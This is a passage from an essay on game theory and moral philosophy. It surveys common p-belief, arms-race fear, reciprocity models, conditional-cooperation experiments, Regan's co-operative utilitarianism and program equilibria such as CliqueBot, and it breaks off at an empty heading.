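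The players can do better with fewer messages. Suppose that Lizzi's computer sends a single message and Joanna's never replies. Lizzi is 99 per cent sure that the message arrived, so hunting stag is worth 3.96 to her if Joanna hunts stag on receiving it. If Joanna receives it, she knows that there is a stag and that Lizzi will hunt it. Both can therefore plan to hunt stag, and when there is one they succeed 99 per cent of the time. Confirmations do harm because a player who expects one takes its absence as bad news.

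Another remedy is to inform both players in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* introduces a mediator who does this, which makes coordination possible if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs at stake. For example, if the mediator sends each hunter a separate message about the stag, a hunter who receives one can be 99 per cent sure that the other has too.

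### Near-certainty at every level

These remedies work although neither makes the stag's presence common knowledge. They meet a weaker condition, *common p-belief*, which Monderer and Samet (1989) identified in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and the same holds at every further level. When *p* equals 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

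Common *p*-belief, like common knowledge, can be tested without checking infinitely many levels. An event is *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has happened. A fact is common *p*-belief if some *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least *p*.

In the single-message version, the relevant event is that there is a stag and the message arrived. When this happens, Joanna is certain of it and Lizzi is 99 per cent sure. The event is therefore 0.99-evident, and the stag's presence is common 0.99-belief. Confidence stays at 0.99 or higher at every level of belief about the other's beliefs, instead of falling by a factor of 0.99 each time.

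This is enough for cooperation if *p* is at least 3/4. Suppose both hunters hunt stag whenever they are at least 3/4 sure of the event. When the event happens, each is at least 3/4 sure that there is a stag and that the other is sure enough to hunt it. Hunting stag is then worth at least 3, which is the value of the hare.

In the electronic mail game, by contrast, the stag's presence is not common *p*-belief for any *p* of 1/2 or more. Any event that could meet the test must begin below the top row of the table. At the row where it begins, one player thinks the true row is probably the one above, where the event has not happened. So Lizzi and Joanna can both be certain that there is a stag while their common belief in it stays below 1/2. That is too low to support hunting the stag when a hare is worth 3, though it would be enough if a hare were worth 1.

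The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes such weaker notions as more plausible where strict common knowledge seems impossible. They make it possible for two hunters to agree on the stag but don't ensure that they will, because hunting hare is still an equilibrium when each expects the other to hunt hare.

### How a small chance of hostility spreads

In the electronic mail game, the players are unsure what the other has learned. They may instead be unsure what the other wants. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two governments that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each government knows its own cost of arming, *c*, which includes political and moral costs, but not the other's. Suppose that being unarmed against an armed rival costs 10 and that being the only one armed brings a benefit of 0.4. A government's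 payoffs are then:

| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Government arms | −*c* | 0.4 − *c* |
| Government does not arm | −10 | 0 |

Suppose also that each government's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, whatever the other's cost is. A government arms regardless of what its rival does if its cost is below 0.4. Only 5 per cent of governments are hostile in this sense. The other 95 per cent are in a stag hunt, where the best outcome is for neither to arm.

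A government that expects only hostile rivals to arm faces a 5 per cent chance of losing 10 if it stays unarmed, an average loss of 0.5. If it arms, it has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 0.4, worth 0.38 on average. It should therefore arm if its cost of arming is below 0.88, which is true of 11 per cent of governments. But its rival can work this out too, and if there is an 11 per cent chance that the other side arms, 18 per cent of governments should arm. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. In the only equilibrium, everyone arms, although two governments drawn at random would both prefer mutual restraint 90 per cent of the time.

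Baliga and Sjöström show exactly when this happens. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a government's cost is at most *c*, and let *d* be the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. The *multiplier condition* is that

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

The left side is the average loss that a government with cost *c* would suffer by staying unarmed if every rival with a lower cost armed. If this loss is at least the cost of arming for every *c*, fear leads every government to arm, however rare hostile governments are. If the condition fails and the benefit of being the only one armed is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments stay unarmed.

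The condition fails when governments with low costs are rare. If *F*(*c*) is (*c*/8)² instead of *c*/8, hostile governments make up 0.25 per cent of the total, and the series stops before the share that arms reaches 0.3 per cent. When all costs are equally likely, the same share of hostile governments is enough to make everyone arm. The fear also has to be mutual. If one side's cost is common knowledge and not too low, there is an equilibrium in which that side stays unarmed and the other arms only if it is hostile.

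### When talk stops the spread

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which governments' messages are informative, because some governments care more than others about matching what their rival does. This result is not obvious, since every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Aumann raised this objection to messages in stag hunts.

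Before deciding whether to arm, each government calls itself a dove or a hawk. Governments with the lowest costs of arming, which Baliga and Sjöström call very tough, say "dove", and so do those with high costs, which they call normal. Those in between, the fairly tough, say "hawk". If both governments say "hawk", neither arms. If only one does, both arm. If both say "dove", only the very tough arm.

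No government gains by changing its message. A normal government that said "hawk" would end up in more arms races. A very tough government says "dove" so that normal rivals stay unarmed and it can arm against them. A fairly tough government says "hawk", which gives up that advantage but means it always makes the same choice as its rival.

With the numbers above, one such equilibrium has 19 per cent of governments very tough, 17 per cent fairly tough and 64 per cent normal. A government that hears "dove" puts the chance that its rival will arm at 23 per cent, so it should arm if its own cost is below 2.6. But fairly tough governments, with costs between about 1.5 and 2.9, have all said "hawk". Every normal government therefore has a cost above 2.9 and no reason to arm, which stops the fear from spreading further.

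Before the messages, both sides were certain to arm. With them, both arm in 32 per cent of encounters, only one arms in 24 per cent, and neither arms in 44 per cent. The messages help more when hostile governments are rarer. If arming alone brought a smaller benefit, and the share of hostile governments fell from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent as a result, neither side would arm in about 86 per cent of encounters. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this figure can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, but even one hostile government in a thousand leaves a considerable risk that at least one side will arm.

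There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Talk does not help if each side is known to prefer arming whatever the other does, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each type. Britain made sincere peaceful offers to Germany in 1912, and Hitler signed a naval agreement in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. These cases illustrate the strategies but do not show that governments choose their messages for the reasons in the model.

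### Repaying kindness and playing one's part

A partner who would profit from defecting needs a motive for cooperating as well as reassurance. An obvious candidate is a wish to repay kindness. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, argue that this motive cannot by itself explain trust that benefits both sides.

Their example is a game in which one player moves first. He can hold, which gives both players 0, or send. If he sends, the second player can return, which gives both of them 1, or keep, which gives her 3 and him −1. Suppose that he sends because he is sure she will return, that she does return, and that both understand each other correctly. Suppose also that she would sometimes have kept if she had faced the same choice without any move by him. Her behaviour then looks like a response to his trust.

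The economist Matthew Rabin proposed the best-known model of repaying kindness in 1993. In his model, a player is kind if he gives the other more than the average of the most and least he could have given her, leaving out any option that is worse for both. The first player believes that sending will give both players 1, while holding gives both 0. Holding is worse for both, so it is left out, and sending is sensible rather than kind. The second player therefore has no kindness to repay and keeps the 3, which the first player should have foreseen. Isoni and Sugden call this the *Paradox of Trust*.

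The second player is like a worker whose employer pays more than the going wage because he expects extra effort in return. The worker may conclude that he is only trying to increase his profit and that she owes him nothing. The more confident he is that she will work harder, the less generous the wage looks to her.

Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger had avoided this result in 2004 by changing which options count. Their model excludes holding only if it would be wasteful whatever the second player did, and it would not be wasteful if she kept. Both options therefore count. Holding gives her 0 and sending gives her 1, which is more than the average of 0.5, so sending is kind and she may want to repay it.

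Isoni and Sugden object that this gives strange results when the payoffs from keeping vary. Sending counts as kind if keeping gives the first player 0.5 and the second player −0.5, but not if it gives both of them 0.5. Yet in both cases the second player would return out of self-interest, and the first would gain by sending whatever the second did.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) accept in *Modelling Kindness* that this is a flaw and correct it. In their revised definition, an option does not count if another never leaves the player himself worse off and sometimes leaves him better off. Sending is then not kind in either of the altered games, but it is still kind in the original game, where the player could lose by sending.

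Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also argue that an act can be kind even if the person expects to gain from it. We do not think our friends unkind just because they enjoy our company. In Rabin's model, sending is kind as long as the first player thinks the chance that the second player will return is at most 1/2, but its kindness drops to zero once that chance is any higher. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger find this jump psychologically implausible.

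Their correction answers the objection about the altered games. It does not settle the psychological question of whether people feel they owe something to a person who expected to profit. A second player might also return because she does not want to disappoint the first player. Isoni and Sugden accept that this could explain her behaviour, but point out that living up to someone's expectations is different from repaying his kindness.

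Their own proposal is *reciprocal cooperation*, a motive to play one's part in a mutually beneficial practice if others play theirs. If he does his part by sending, she does hers by returning. It does not matter that he expected to gain, since both sides are supposed to gain from cooperating.

They base this on a model of contributions to shared goods that Sugden published in 1984. In simplified form, each person considers how much he would want everyone to give if all had to give the same amount. He must give that much if the others do, but if someone gives less, he only has to match the smallest contribution. When people contribute at the same time, the circularity returns because each person's obligation depends on what he expects the others to give. If everyone expects the others to give, everyone is obliged to give, but if everyone expects nothing, nobody is. The motive to meet this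 obligation turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a stag hunt, where beliefs about the others decide the outcome.

### What people do

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured this kind of conditional behaviour in an experiment with 44 students in Zurich. Each student was in a group of four and received 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so contributing one cost the student 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6 in total. The students played only once, so nobody could build a reputation.

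Each student first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a table stating how much to contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. In each group, a die picked one member whose table would count, and the other three made their ordinary contributions. Students didn't have to guess what the others would give when filling in the table, because the chosen member's contribution depended on what the others had actually given. A student who cared only about money would have entered 0 in every row.

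Thirteen students, or about 30 per cent, did so. Another 22, or half, gave more as the others gave more, although only four of them matched the others exactly and most gave somewhat less. Six students gave more as the others' contributions rose to about 10 tokens, and less as they rose further. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

This could explain why contributions usually fall when people play such games repeatedly. Suppose that in a group of four, three people each match the average that the other members gave in the previous round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 12 tokens each, they next give 8, then about 5.3, then about 3.6. Cooperation disappears even though most members are willing to cooperate. The bias towards giving slightly less than the others would make contributions fall even without a free rider.

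Later experiments mostly found the same mix of people. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent. The pattern may not be universal. In a study of contributions to a public programme in rural Mozambique, 57 per cent of participants fitted none of the standard types, and 30 per cent gave less money as others gave more.

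It is less clear why people fill in the table as they do. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that simple altruism does not explain it, because an altruist in this game would give the same amount whatever the others gave. Confusion might explain it. In two small experiments, with 40 and 72 participants, computers replaced the other group members. Computers gain nothing from a contribution, yet the shares of conditional cooperators and free riders were about the same as in earlier experiments with people. Some participants may therefore have misunderstood the game or taken the numbers in the table as a hint.

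*Homo cooperans* (Falk, Boneva and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, which is more directly about expectations. It analyses the choices of 101,123 people in 125 countries. Each participant was paired with a stranger from the same country and could either take $100 or cooperate and take $70. If both cooperated, the researchers also donated $400 to fight climate change. The payoffs were real for only some participants, chosen at random.

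About 69 per cent of participants cooperated. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports that cooperation rates ranged from 28 to 92 per cent across countries. On average, participants expected only 47 per cent to cooperate, and they were too pessimistic in 124 of the 125 countries (University of Bonn, *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others' willingness to cooperate*, 2026). In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, but the average guess was 48 per cent. People who expected more cooperation were more likely to cooperate themselves, and this link was much stronger in Finland than in Egypt.

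Such pessimism can stop people from cooperating when they would otherwise have been willing to. Cooperating cost $30 and produced a donation only if the partner cooperated too. Someone who valued the donation at *v* dollars would therefore find cooperating worthwhile if the partner's chance of cooperating was at least 30/*v*. A person who expected 47 per cent to cooperate would have to value the donation at $64 or more, while a person who knew the true figure would cooperate if they valued it at $44 or more.

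The link between expectations and choices does not prove that expectations affect choices, since people who plan to cooperate may assume that others will too. Falk and colleagues therefore told a randomly chosen group that most people in the world consider climate change a serious problem. This made participants expect more cooperation and cooperate more themselves. But the message may also have made the donation seem more important, so the change in expectations may not explain the whole effect.

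The link also does not show that participants wanted to reciprocate. Someone who cared only about the climate would also have been more willing to give up $30 if the partner was likely to cooperate, because there was no donation unless the partner cooperated. The Zurich experiment is better evidence of reciprocity, because a contribution there did the same amount of good whatever the others gave. But participants were told what the others had contributed, so they did not have to form the belief that two conditional cooperators need about each other. Neither experiment shows whether people reason about what others expect of them or simply assume that most people will cooperate.

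## Finding the cooperators by elimination

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan treats the mutual dependence between conditional cooperators as a problem for utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about the best consequences they can. Each of his agents first counts everyone else as a cooperator, then drops those who turn out to be unwilling or mistaken. The remaining agents act together. Regan argues that this procedure is not circular.

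### Whiff and Poof

Whiff and Poof each have a button and must decide whether to push it. Neither can influence the other's choice. Both care only about how good the overall result is, so each outcome needs just one number:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

As in the stag hunt, there are two equilibria and both agents prefer the same one. But unlike a hare hunter, an agent who doesn't push isn't safe, because the result is 0 if the other pushes.

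Act-utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Whiff should push if Poof does, but not otherwise, since pushing alone would bring 0 instead of 6. The same goes for Poof. So if neither pushes, both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, but the result is 4 worse than it could have been.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational people of goodwill would choose the better outcome in a case like this. Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should both push, but replies that this conclusion comes from common sense, since act-utilitarianism does not rule out the worse outcome. Requiring each person to follow the plan that would be best if everyone followed it would not help either, because Whiff would then have to push even when Poof was not going to.

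Regan wants a theory that is *adaptable*, meaning that those who follow it, whoever and however many they are, produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proves that a theory cannot be adaptable if it only tells agents which acts to perform. Suppose Poof decides by coin toss and, as a result, does not push. An adaptable theory must then tell Whiff not to push. If Whiff also decides by coin toss and does not push, he has complied, and by the same reasoning so has Poof. Yet they get 6 when they could have had 10. An adaptable theory must therefore also govern how agents decide.

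### Harrod's idea and Harrison's objection

Regan calls his theory *co-operative utilitarianism*. Each agent should identify the others who are willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences, then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it behaves. If Whiff and Poof are both willing and recognise each other, both push. If Poof is unwilling and won't push, the group consists of Whiff alone, and his best plan is not to push.

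The economist Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in *Utilitarianism revised* (1936). He was discussing practices such as promise-keeping, which do good if everyone follows them. When some people don't, Harrod's "second refinement" is to ask whether the practice would still do enough good if only moral people followed it. Since nobody is perfectly moral, he included anyone "sufficiently moral to act disinterestedly in this kind of case".

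In the early 1950s, the philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan thinks Harrison was wrong about this but right that the idea faces serious difficulties. To be a successful cooperator, Whiff must be right about who the other cooperators are. He must therefore be right about whether Poof is one, which depends on whether Poof is right about Whiff. Sobel (1985), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, notes that similar circularities threaten theories like Gauthier's, whose constrained maximizers must also recognise one another.

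There is also a risk of requiring too much knowledge. If Whiff had to know whether Poof would push before counting him as a cooperator, Whiff would already know enough to apply act-utilitarianism and would have no reason to look for cooperators.

### Three false starts

Regan therefore looks for a procedure that each agent can follow individually. He uses "identify" and "ascertain" to mean only forming a correct belief, no matter how the agent arrives at it. The belief may be about something the other agent has yet to do.

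He calls his first attempt FS#1, for "False Start #1":

1. Be willing to do whatever step 5 requires.
2. Identify the others who are trying to follow this procedure and are also willing.
3. Ascertain how everyone else is behaving.
4. Work out the best plan for yourself and the willing others.
5. Do your part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps correctly, both push. If Poof is unwilling to cooperate, Whiff realises this at step 2 and chooses the best response to whatever Poof does. The procedure fails when Poof is willing but makes a mistake. Suppose he wrongly concludes at step 4 that the best plan is for only Whiff to push. Whiff makes no mistakes and pushes, Poof does not, and the result is 0. Whiff could have secured 6 by not pushing, so FS#1 is not adaptable.

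FS#2 adds a check after step 4. Each agent looks for errors that the others made at steps 2, 3 or 4, drops anyone who made one, and returns to step 3 with a smaller group. Whiff would now catch Poof's mistake about the plan. But Poof might make his first mistake during the check, by wrongly deciding that Whiff has made an error. Poof then drops Whiff, expects him not to push, and does not push either. Whiff has found nothing wrong with Poof's earlier steps, so he pushes, and the result is 0 again.

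In FS#3, each agent also checks for errors made during the first check. Poof can defeat this by making his first mistake in the second check. A third check would catch that mistake, but he could then make his first mistake in the third check, and the same problem arises with every further check.

Regan rejects one possible solution, a single check that also covers itself, which he calls step 4\*. Each agent would drop anyone who made an error at steps 2, 3 or 4, or at step 4\* itself. He considers this patently circular, because whether Whiff should drop Poof at step 4\* depends on whether Poof makes an error there, and that depends on whether Whiff does.

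### Procedure P

Regan's solution is a procedure that he calls P. In simplified form, it goes like this:

| Step | What the agent does | Where it goes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counts every other agent as a possible cooperator | Step 1 |
| 1 | Drops anyone who will not act on their own conclusions | Step 2 |
| 2 | Takes the group to be itself and everyone it has not dropped | Step 3 |
| 3 | Ascertains how the agents outside the group behave | Step 4 |
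| 4 | Works out the best plan for the group | Step 5 |
| 5 | Checks whether any other member made an error at an earlier step or skipped one | If so, drops those members and returns to step 2; if not, step 6 |
| 6 | Checks whether any other member is going back to step 2 again | If so, drops those who are not and returns to step 2; if not, step 7 |
| 7 | Does its part in the latest plan | Stops |

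At step 1, an agent drops people who would ignore the results of their own checks, or who would reach the end and then act on impulse. Being mistaken doesn't rule anyone out, so someone with a bad plan passes if they would act on it.

P can handle the mistakes that made the earlier procedures fail. If Poof gets the plan wrong at step 4, Whiff discovers this at step 5, drops him from the list of cooperators and works out what to do alone. If Poof is not going to push, Whiff doesn't push either, and the outcome is worth 6.

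Suppose Poof's first mistake comes at step 5, where he wrongly drops Whiff. Whiff cannot catch this at his own step 5, because he checks only earlier steps. But the mistake sends Poof back to step 2. Whiff notices this at step 6 and goes back too. When Whiff next reaches step 5, Poof's mistake is in the past, so Whiff finds it and drops Poof.

Poof can't escape detection by misjudging at step 6 whether Whiff is stopping, as long as Poof acts on his beliefs and Whiff follows P correctly. If Poof goes round again because he thinks Whiff will, Whiff sees this and goes round again, so Poof was right. If Poof stops because he thinks Whiff is stopping, Whiff stops too.

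Regan proves that P is adaptable for any finite number of agents, assuming at first that there is always a single best plan. Agents who follow P correctly never drop each other, because they drop only agents who have made a mistake. They therefore agree at every stage about who is in the group and what its best plan is. By the time they stop, they have dropped everyone who made a mistake, and they all act on the same plan.

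### Why P is not circular

Step 4\* was circular because an agent could get it right only by knowing whether another agent got the same step right. P has no step like this. At step 5, Whiff judges whether Poof was correct, but only about earlier steps. At steps 1 and 6, he needs to know whether Poof will act on his own conclusions and whether Poof goes back to step 2, but not whether Poof will be right to do so.

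Whiff also never has to ask whether a fellow cooperator will push. He looks directly at final acts only at step 3, for agents he has already dropped from the group. If Poof is still in the group, Whiff needs to know that Poof has made no mistakes so far and will act on the plan as Poof sees it. Whiff would need different information to apply act-utilitarianism.

Regan found one place where P needs a small repair. At step 5, Whiff has to check whether Poof judged him correctly at step 1. The answer depends partly on whether Whiff will later act on his own conclusions, so he seems to need to know his own decisions in advance. Regan has Whiff assume that he will act on them, so if Poof dropped him at step 1, Whiff treats this as Poof's mistake. If Whiff does act on his conclusions, the assumption is true. If he doesn't, he has failed to follow P anyway, and a further error makes no difference.

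### When to stop

Regan admits that P does not tell the group when to stop. Suppose Whiff and Poof reach step 6 together without having made any mistakes. Each should stop if the other stops, and go round again if the other does. They therefore follow P correctly whether they both stop or both go on.

Whiff and Poof are now like the two agents who each do whatever the other does, except that the circularity is now about when to stop checking rather than whether to cooperate. This does less harm. Two copiers could end up defecting, but another round of checking would only take Whiff and Poof some time and leave their plan unchanged.

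Regan argues that the agents cannot repeat the steps forever, because no agent can take infinitely many steps, and once all the others have stopped, the last one must soon stop too. This explains why the process ends but not why it should end in any particular round. If Whiff and Poof each wait to see what the other does at step 6, neither will get any further.

They could also get out of step, with Whiff stopping while Poof goes round again. Each should have matched the other's choice, so both have made an error. Neither has followed P, and Regan's guarantee does not apply to them. In simple cases, Regan expects people to assume that everyone will stop at the first opportunity. That assumption would keep them in step, but it is an extra instruction, like Philipps's default for agents with the same rule.

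### Could anyone apply it?

Regan devised P to show that a theory like his is logically possible, and does not expect people to work through it. In practice, he recommends something close to FS#1. People should judge as best they can who is willing to cooperate and what everyone else will do, then act on the best plan for the willing. In a large group, they can estimate how many people in each position are willing instead of identifying each one. Regan accepts that people who do this will often fall short of the full theory, just as act-utilitarians who rely on rules of thumb often fall short of theirs.

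Even agents who know that they are all willing may not know which plan to follow. Suppose the result is 10 if Whiff and Poof both push or if neither does, and 0 otherwise. If each picks at random, they have an even chance of success. Regan draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination and suggests that they look for a cue, such as what they did last time. If there is none, they may do better to aim for a slightly worse outcome that stands out. For example, they might have three ways of matching each other, two worth 3 and one worth 2. Guessing between the two better ones brings 1.5 on average, but if both aim for the third, they are sure of 2.

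Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, objects to requiring correct beliefs at all. An infant may be able to push a button but not to form any belief about the best plan for a group. If people can be obliged to do only what they can do, the infant cannot be obliged to follow Regan's procedure. Portmore credits this objection to a 1984 work by Barley.

Regan had argued that an agent only needs to be capable of holding the right beliefs, even if it cannot tell which ones they are. He meant agents who meet some minimum standard of competence, which would exclude the infant. This reply does not help with a variant in which a neuroscientist's electrodes prevent the belief from forming. Nor does it help if Poof is perverse, becoming unwilling if Whiff believes him willing and willing if Whiff believes him unwilling, because any belief Whiff holds about Poof's willingness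 is then false. Regan raised this last case himself and considered such cases rare, but he was not sure how to deal with them.

Following the procedure can also do harm. In another of Regan's examples, a mad telepath will blow up Macy's department store if Whiff applies co-operative utilitarianism. Portmore argues that no theory concerned with consequences should require Whiff to do so. Regan concedes that the theory goes wrong here but argues that every theory must go wrong somewhere. A theory cannot be adaptable if it tells agents only how to act, but if it requires anything more, a telepath might punish them for complying.

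A more ordinary problem is that identifying other cooperators takes time. In the comments on a blog post, *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), one reader imagines a button that works only for a moment. Agents who had to identify each other first would push it too late, while act-utilitarians might happen to push it in time. The reply is that forming a correct belief need not take a long inquiry, though a version of the problem remains if even forming the belief takes too long.

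Sobel questions whether Regan's theory gives an individual any new advice, because he thinks it permits exactly the same acts as act-utilitarianism. Under both theories, Whiff should push if Poof pushes and should not push if Poof doesn't. The theories differ in what they require of everyone together. If neither agent pushes, both may satisfy act-utilitarianism, but they cannot both satisfy Regan's theory. If Sobel is right, the theory's ability to solve coordination problems is no reason for an individual to prefer it.

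Sobel also remarks that people who accept the theory could have "unfortunately convergent true beliefs" about each other, perhaps through lucky guesses. For instance, each might correctly expect the other not to push. By the standards of P, at least one of them must have made an error, but perhaps neither can tell. Regan answers Harrison by showing that mutual recognition can be defined without a circle, but he does not give agents a way to achieve it, because P does not specify where their correct beliefs come from. A later method for groups of programs fills this gap by having them search for proofs about one another.

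One alternative is to give groups obligations of their own, as Earl Conee suggested in a 1983 review of Regan's book. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar proposal in the comments on *Co-operative Utilitarianism*. On this view, Whiff and Poof together ought to push, even though Whiff alone ought not to push if Poof won't. This removes the need for a fixed procedure. But individuals make the decisions, as the reply to Ord points out, and each could do what he individually ought to do and still end up with the worse result.

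Portmore instead keeps Regan's idea that morality covers attitudes as well as acts, but drops the required procedure. In his version of the button example, a letter C appears on the forehead of anyone who wants everyone to cooperate. Coop has the letter and pushes his button only if his partner, Uncoop, has it too. Uncoop could therefore bring about the best result by coming to want everyone to cooperate and pushing his own button. Coop can rely on the letter because nobody can fake it. Without such a sign, he would have to find out whether his partner was willing to cooperate in some other way, perhaps by examining how his partner makes decisions.

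## Recognising a copy and simulating the other player

A computer program is easier to examine than a person because its code determines how it will act. Game theorists have used this to design a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players can cooperate even if they meet only once and no authority can punish a defector.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses a move for its player. The moves have the same payoffs as in the original game. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

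The economist Preston McAfee worked out the idea in an unpublished 1984 paper, and J. V. Howard (not Nigel Howard, who devised metagames) reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). J. V. Howard credits Binmore with suggesting games between players who have numbers encoding their programs written on their foreheads. Tennenholtz introduced the name "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which builds on John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

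Wärneryd's proof that no set of strategies can be complete uses a strategy that treats every other strategy differently from how that strategy treats its own copy. As a program, this strategy would run its opponent's program against a copy of that program and then make the opposite move. Against its own copy, it would start running itself, which would start another run, and so on, so it would never move. This produces no contradiction, but the rules must deal with programs that never finish. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always finish. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld suggests that a program that never finishes could instead count as defecting (*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, 2022).

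### Commitment by choosing a program

Gauthier's constrained maximizer would gain by defecting once its partner had decided to cooperate. The program game removes this opportunity, because a player decides only once, when submitting the program. A player who wants the payoff of 3 has to submit a program that defects, and the partner's program reads the text of that program before it moves.

This shows what players can achieve if they can bind themselves in a way that others can check, and if they have some guarantee that the program they read is the one that will act. It does not show that an agent who is free to reconsider has a reason to cooperate, which is what Gauthier wanted to prove.

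### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all proposed this program, which later authors call *CliqueBot*.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. The pair of CliqueBots is therefore a program equilibrium. CliqueBot's condition is not circular, because a program can compare two texts without predicting what the other program will do.

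Howard imagines a tournament in which five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. A defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, or 9 in total. A CliqueBot gets 1 against each of the five defectors and 2 against each of the four other CliqueBots, or 13 in total. In the stag hunt, a hunter had to be at least 3/4 sure that his partner would cooperate, but here a single copy among many defectors is enough to put CliqueBot ahead. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, however. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium of the original game in which the players do not randomize is also an equilibrium of the program game.

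### How a program can contain its own text

To make the comparison, CliqueBot needs its own text. In some versions of the game, every program receives its own text along with its opponent's. Otherwise, the program seems to need to contain a copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy, and so on.

In Howard's solution, the program stores only half of itself. He first gives it in English, as instructions to check that the other text starts with a certain passage and then repeats that passage in quotation marks. The passage is a copy of the instructions and is quoted after them. The whole text is therefore the instructions followed by a quotation of the instructions, so a copy of it passes the check.

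Howard also wrote a version in the programming language BASIC. It has eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and a final line that marks the end. The program first compares the stored lines with the first half of the opponent's text. It then goes through them again, putting the word "DATA" in front of each line and comparing the result with the second half. Programmers call a program that can reproduce its own text a *quine*.

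Howard argues that two players with the same program can still be separate individuals who face a dilemma, since the programs could compare only the parts that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. One can also write two different programs that recognise each other but not themselves. His method avoids the weakness of green beards, which a defector could have too. It identifies a cooperator by the rule that makes it cooperate, so a player that changes the rule also loses the sign.

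### Which outcomes programs can enforce

Comparing texts can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can obtain it by some choice of strategies, possibly random ones, and each player gets at least its *minimax* payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Game theorists call results like this *folk theorems*, after a similar one about repeated games.

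In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, so programs can also sustain the unequal payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4 that Wärneryd's classes allow. The players get these payoffs if one always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. The less cooperative player could cooperate as little as half the time, which would leave its partner with 1.

To prove the theorem, Tennenholtz wrote a single program for all the players to submit. It lists the strategy each player should follow and, for each player, a punishment the others can impose. If all the texts match, every program plays its assigned part. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its minimax payoff. The theorem doesn't determine which of the many possible outcomes the players will choose, so they still have to agree on one.

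### Contracts that refer to each other

People make conditional commitments too, for example when a shop promises to match its competitors' prices. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues show in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* how careless wording can make such commitments circular. Suppose two shops each advertise televisions for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

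Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, a newspaper could require every advertisement to state a price and a rule for responding to the competitor's *stated* price. Both shops would then sell at $450.

In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can hire lawyers to act for them. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the lawyers know each other's types, a spouse never does worse by hiring a flexible lawyer than by hiring a tough one or acting alone, and if both spouses hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate. As in Wärneryd's model, each side needs to recognise only the class the other belongs to.

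Kalai and colleagues can also sustain outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs cannot. Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two firms that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. If the firms draw lots for who enters, each expects 5. If they randomize separately, they will sometimes both enter or both stay out, and on equal terms each can expect at most about 2.8.

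Each commitment therefore includes a number between 0 and 1, and the two numbers together decide the lottery. The firms could, for instance, add them and keep only the part after the decimal point. If either firm picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the lottery.

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), by the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, studies contracts written as logical formulas. Each formula sets one party's action based on a number that encodes the other party's formula. Two contracts can therefore refer to each other without either containing the other's full text.

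### Why one changed comment ends cooperation

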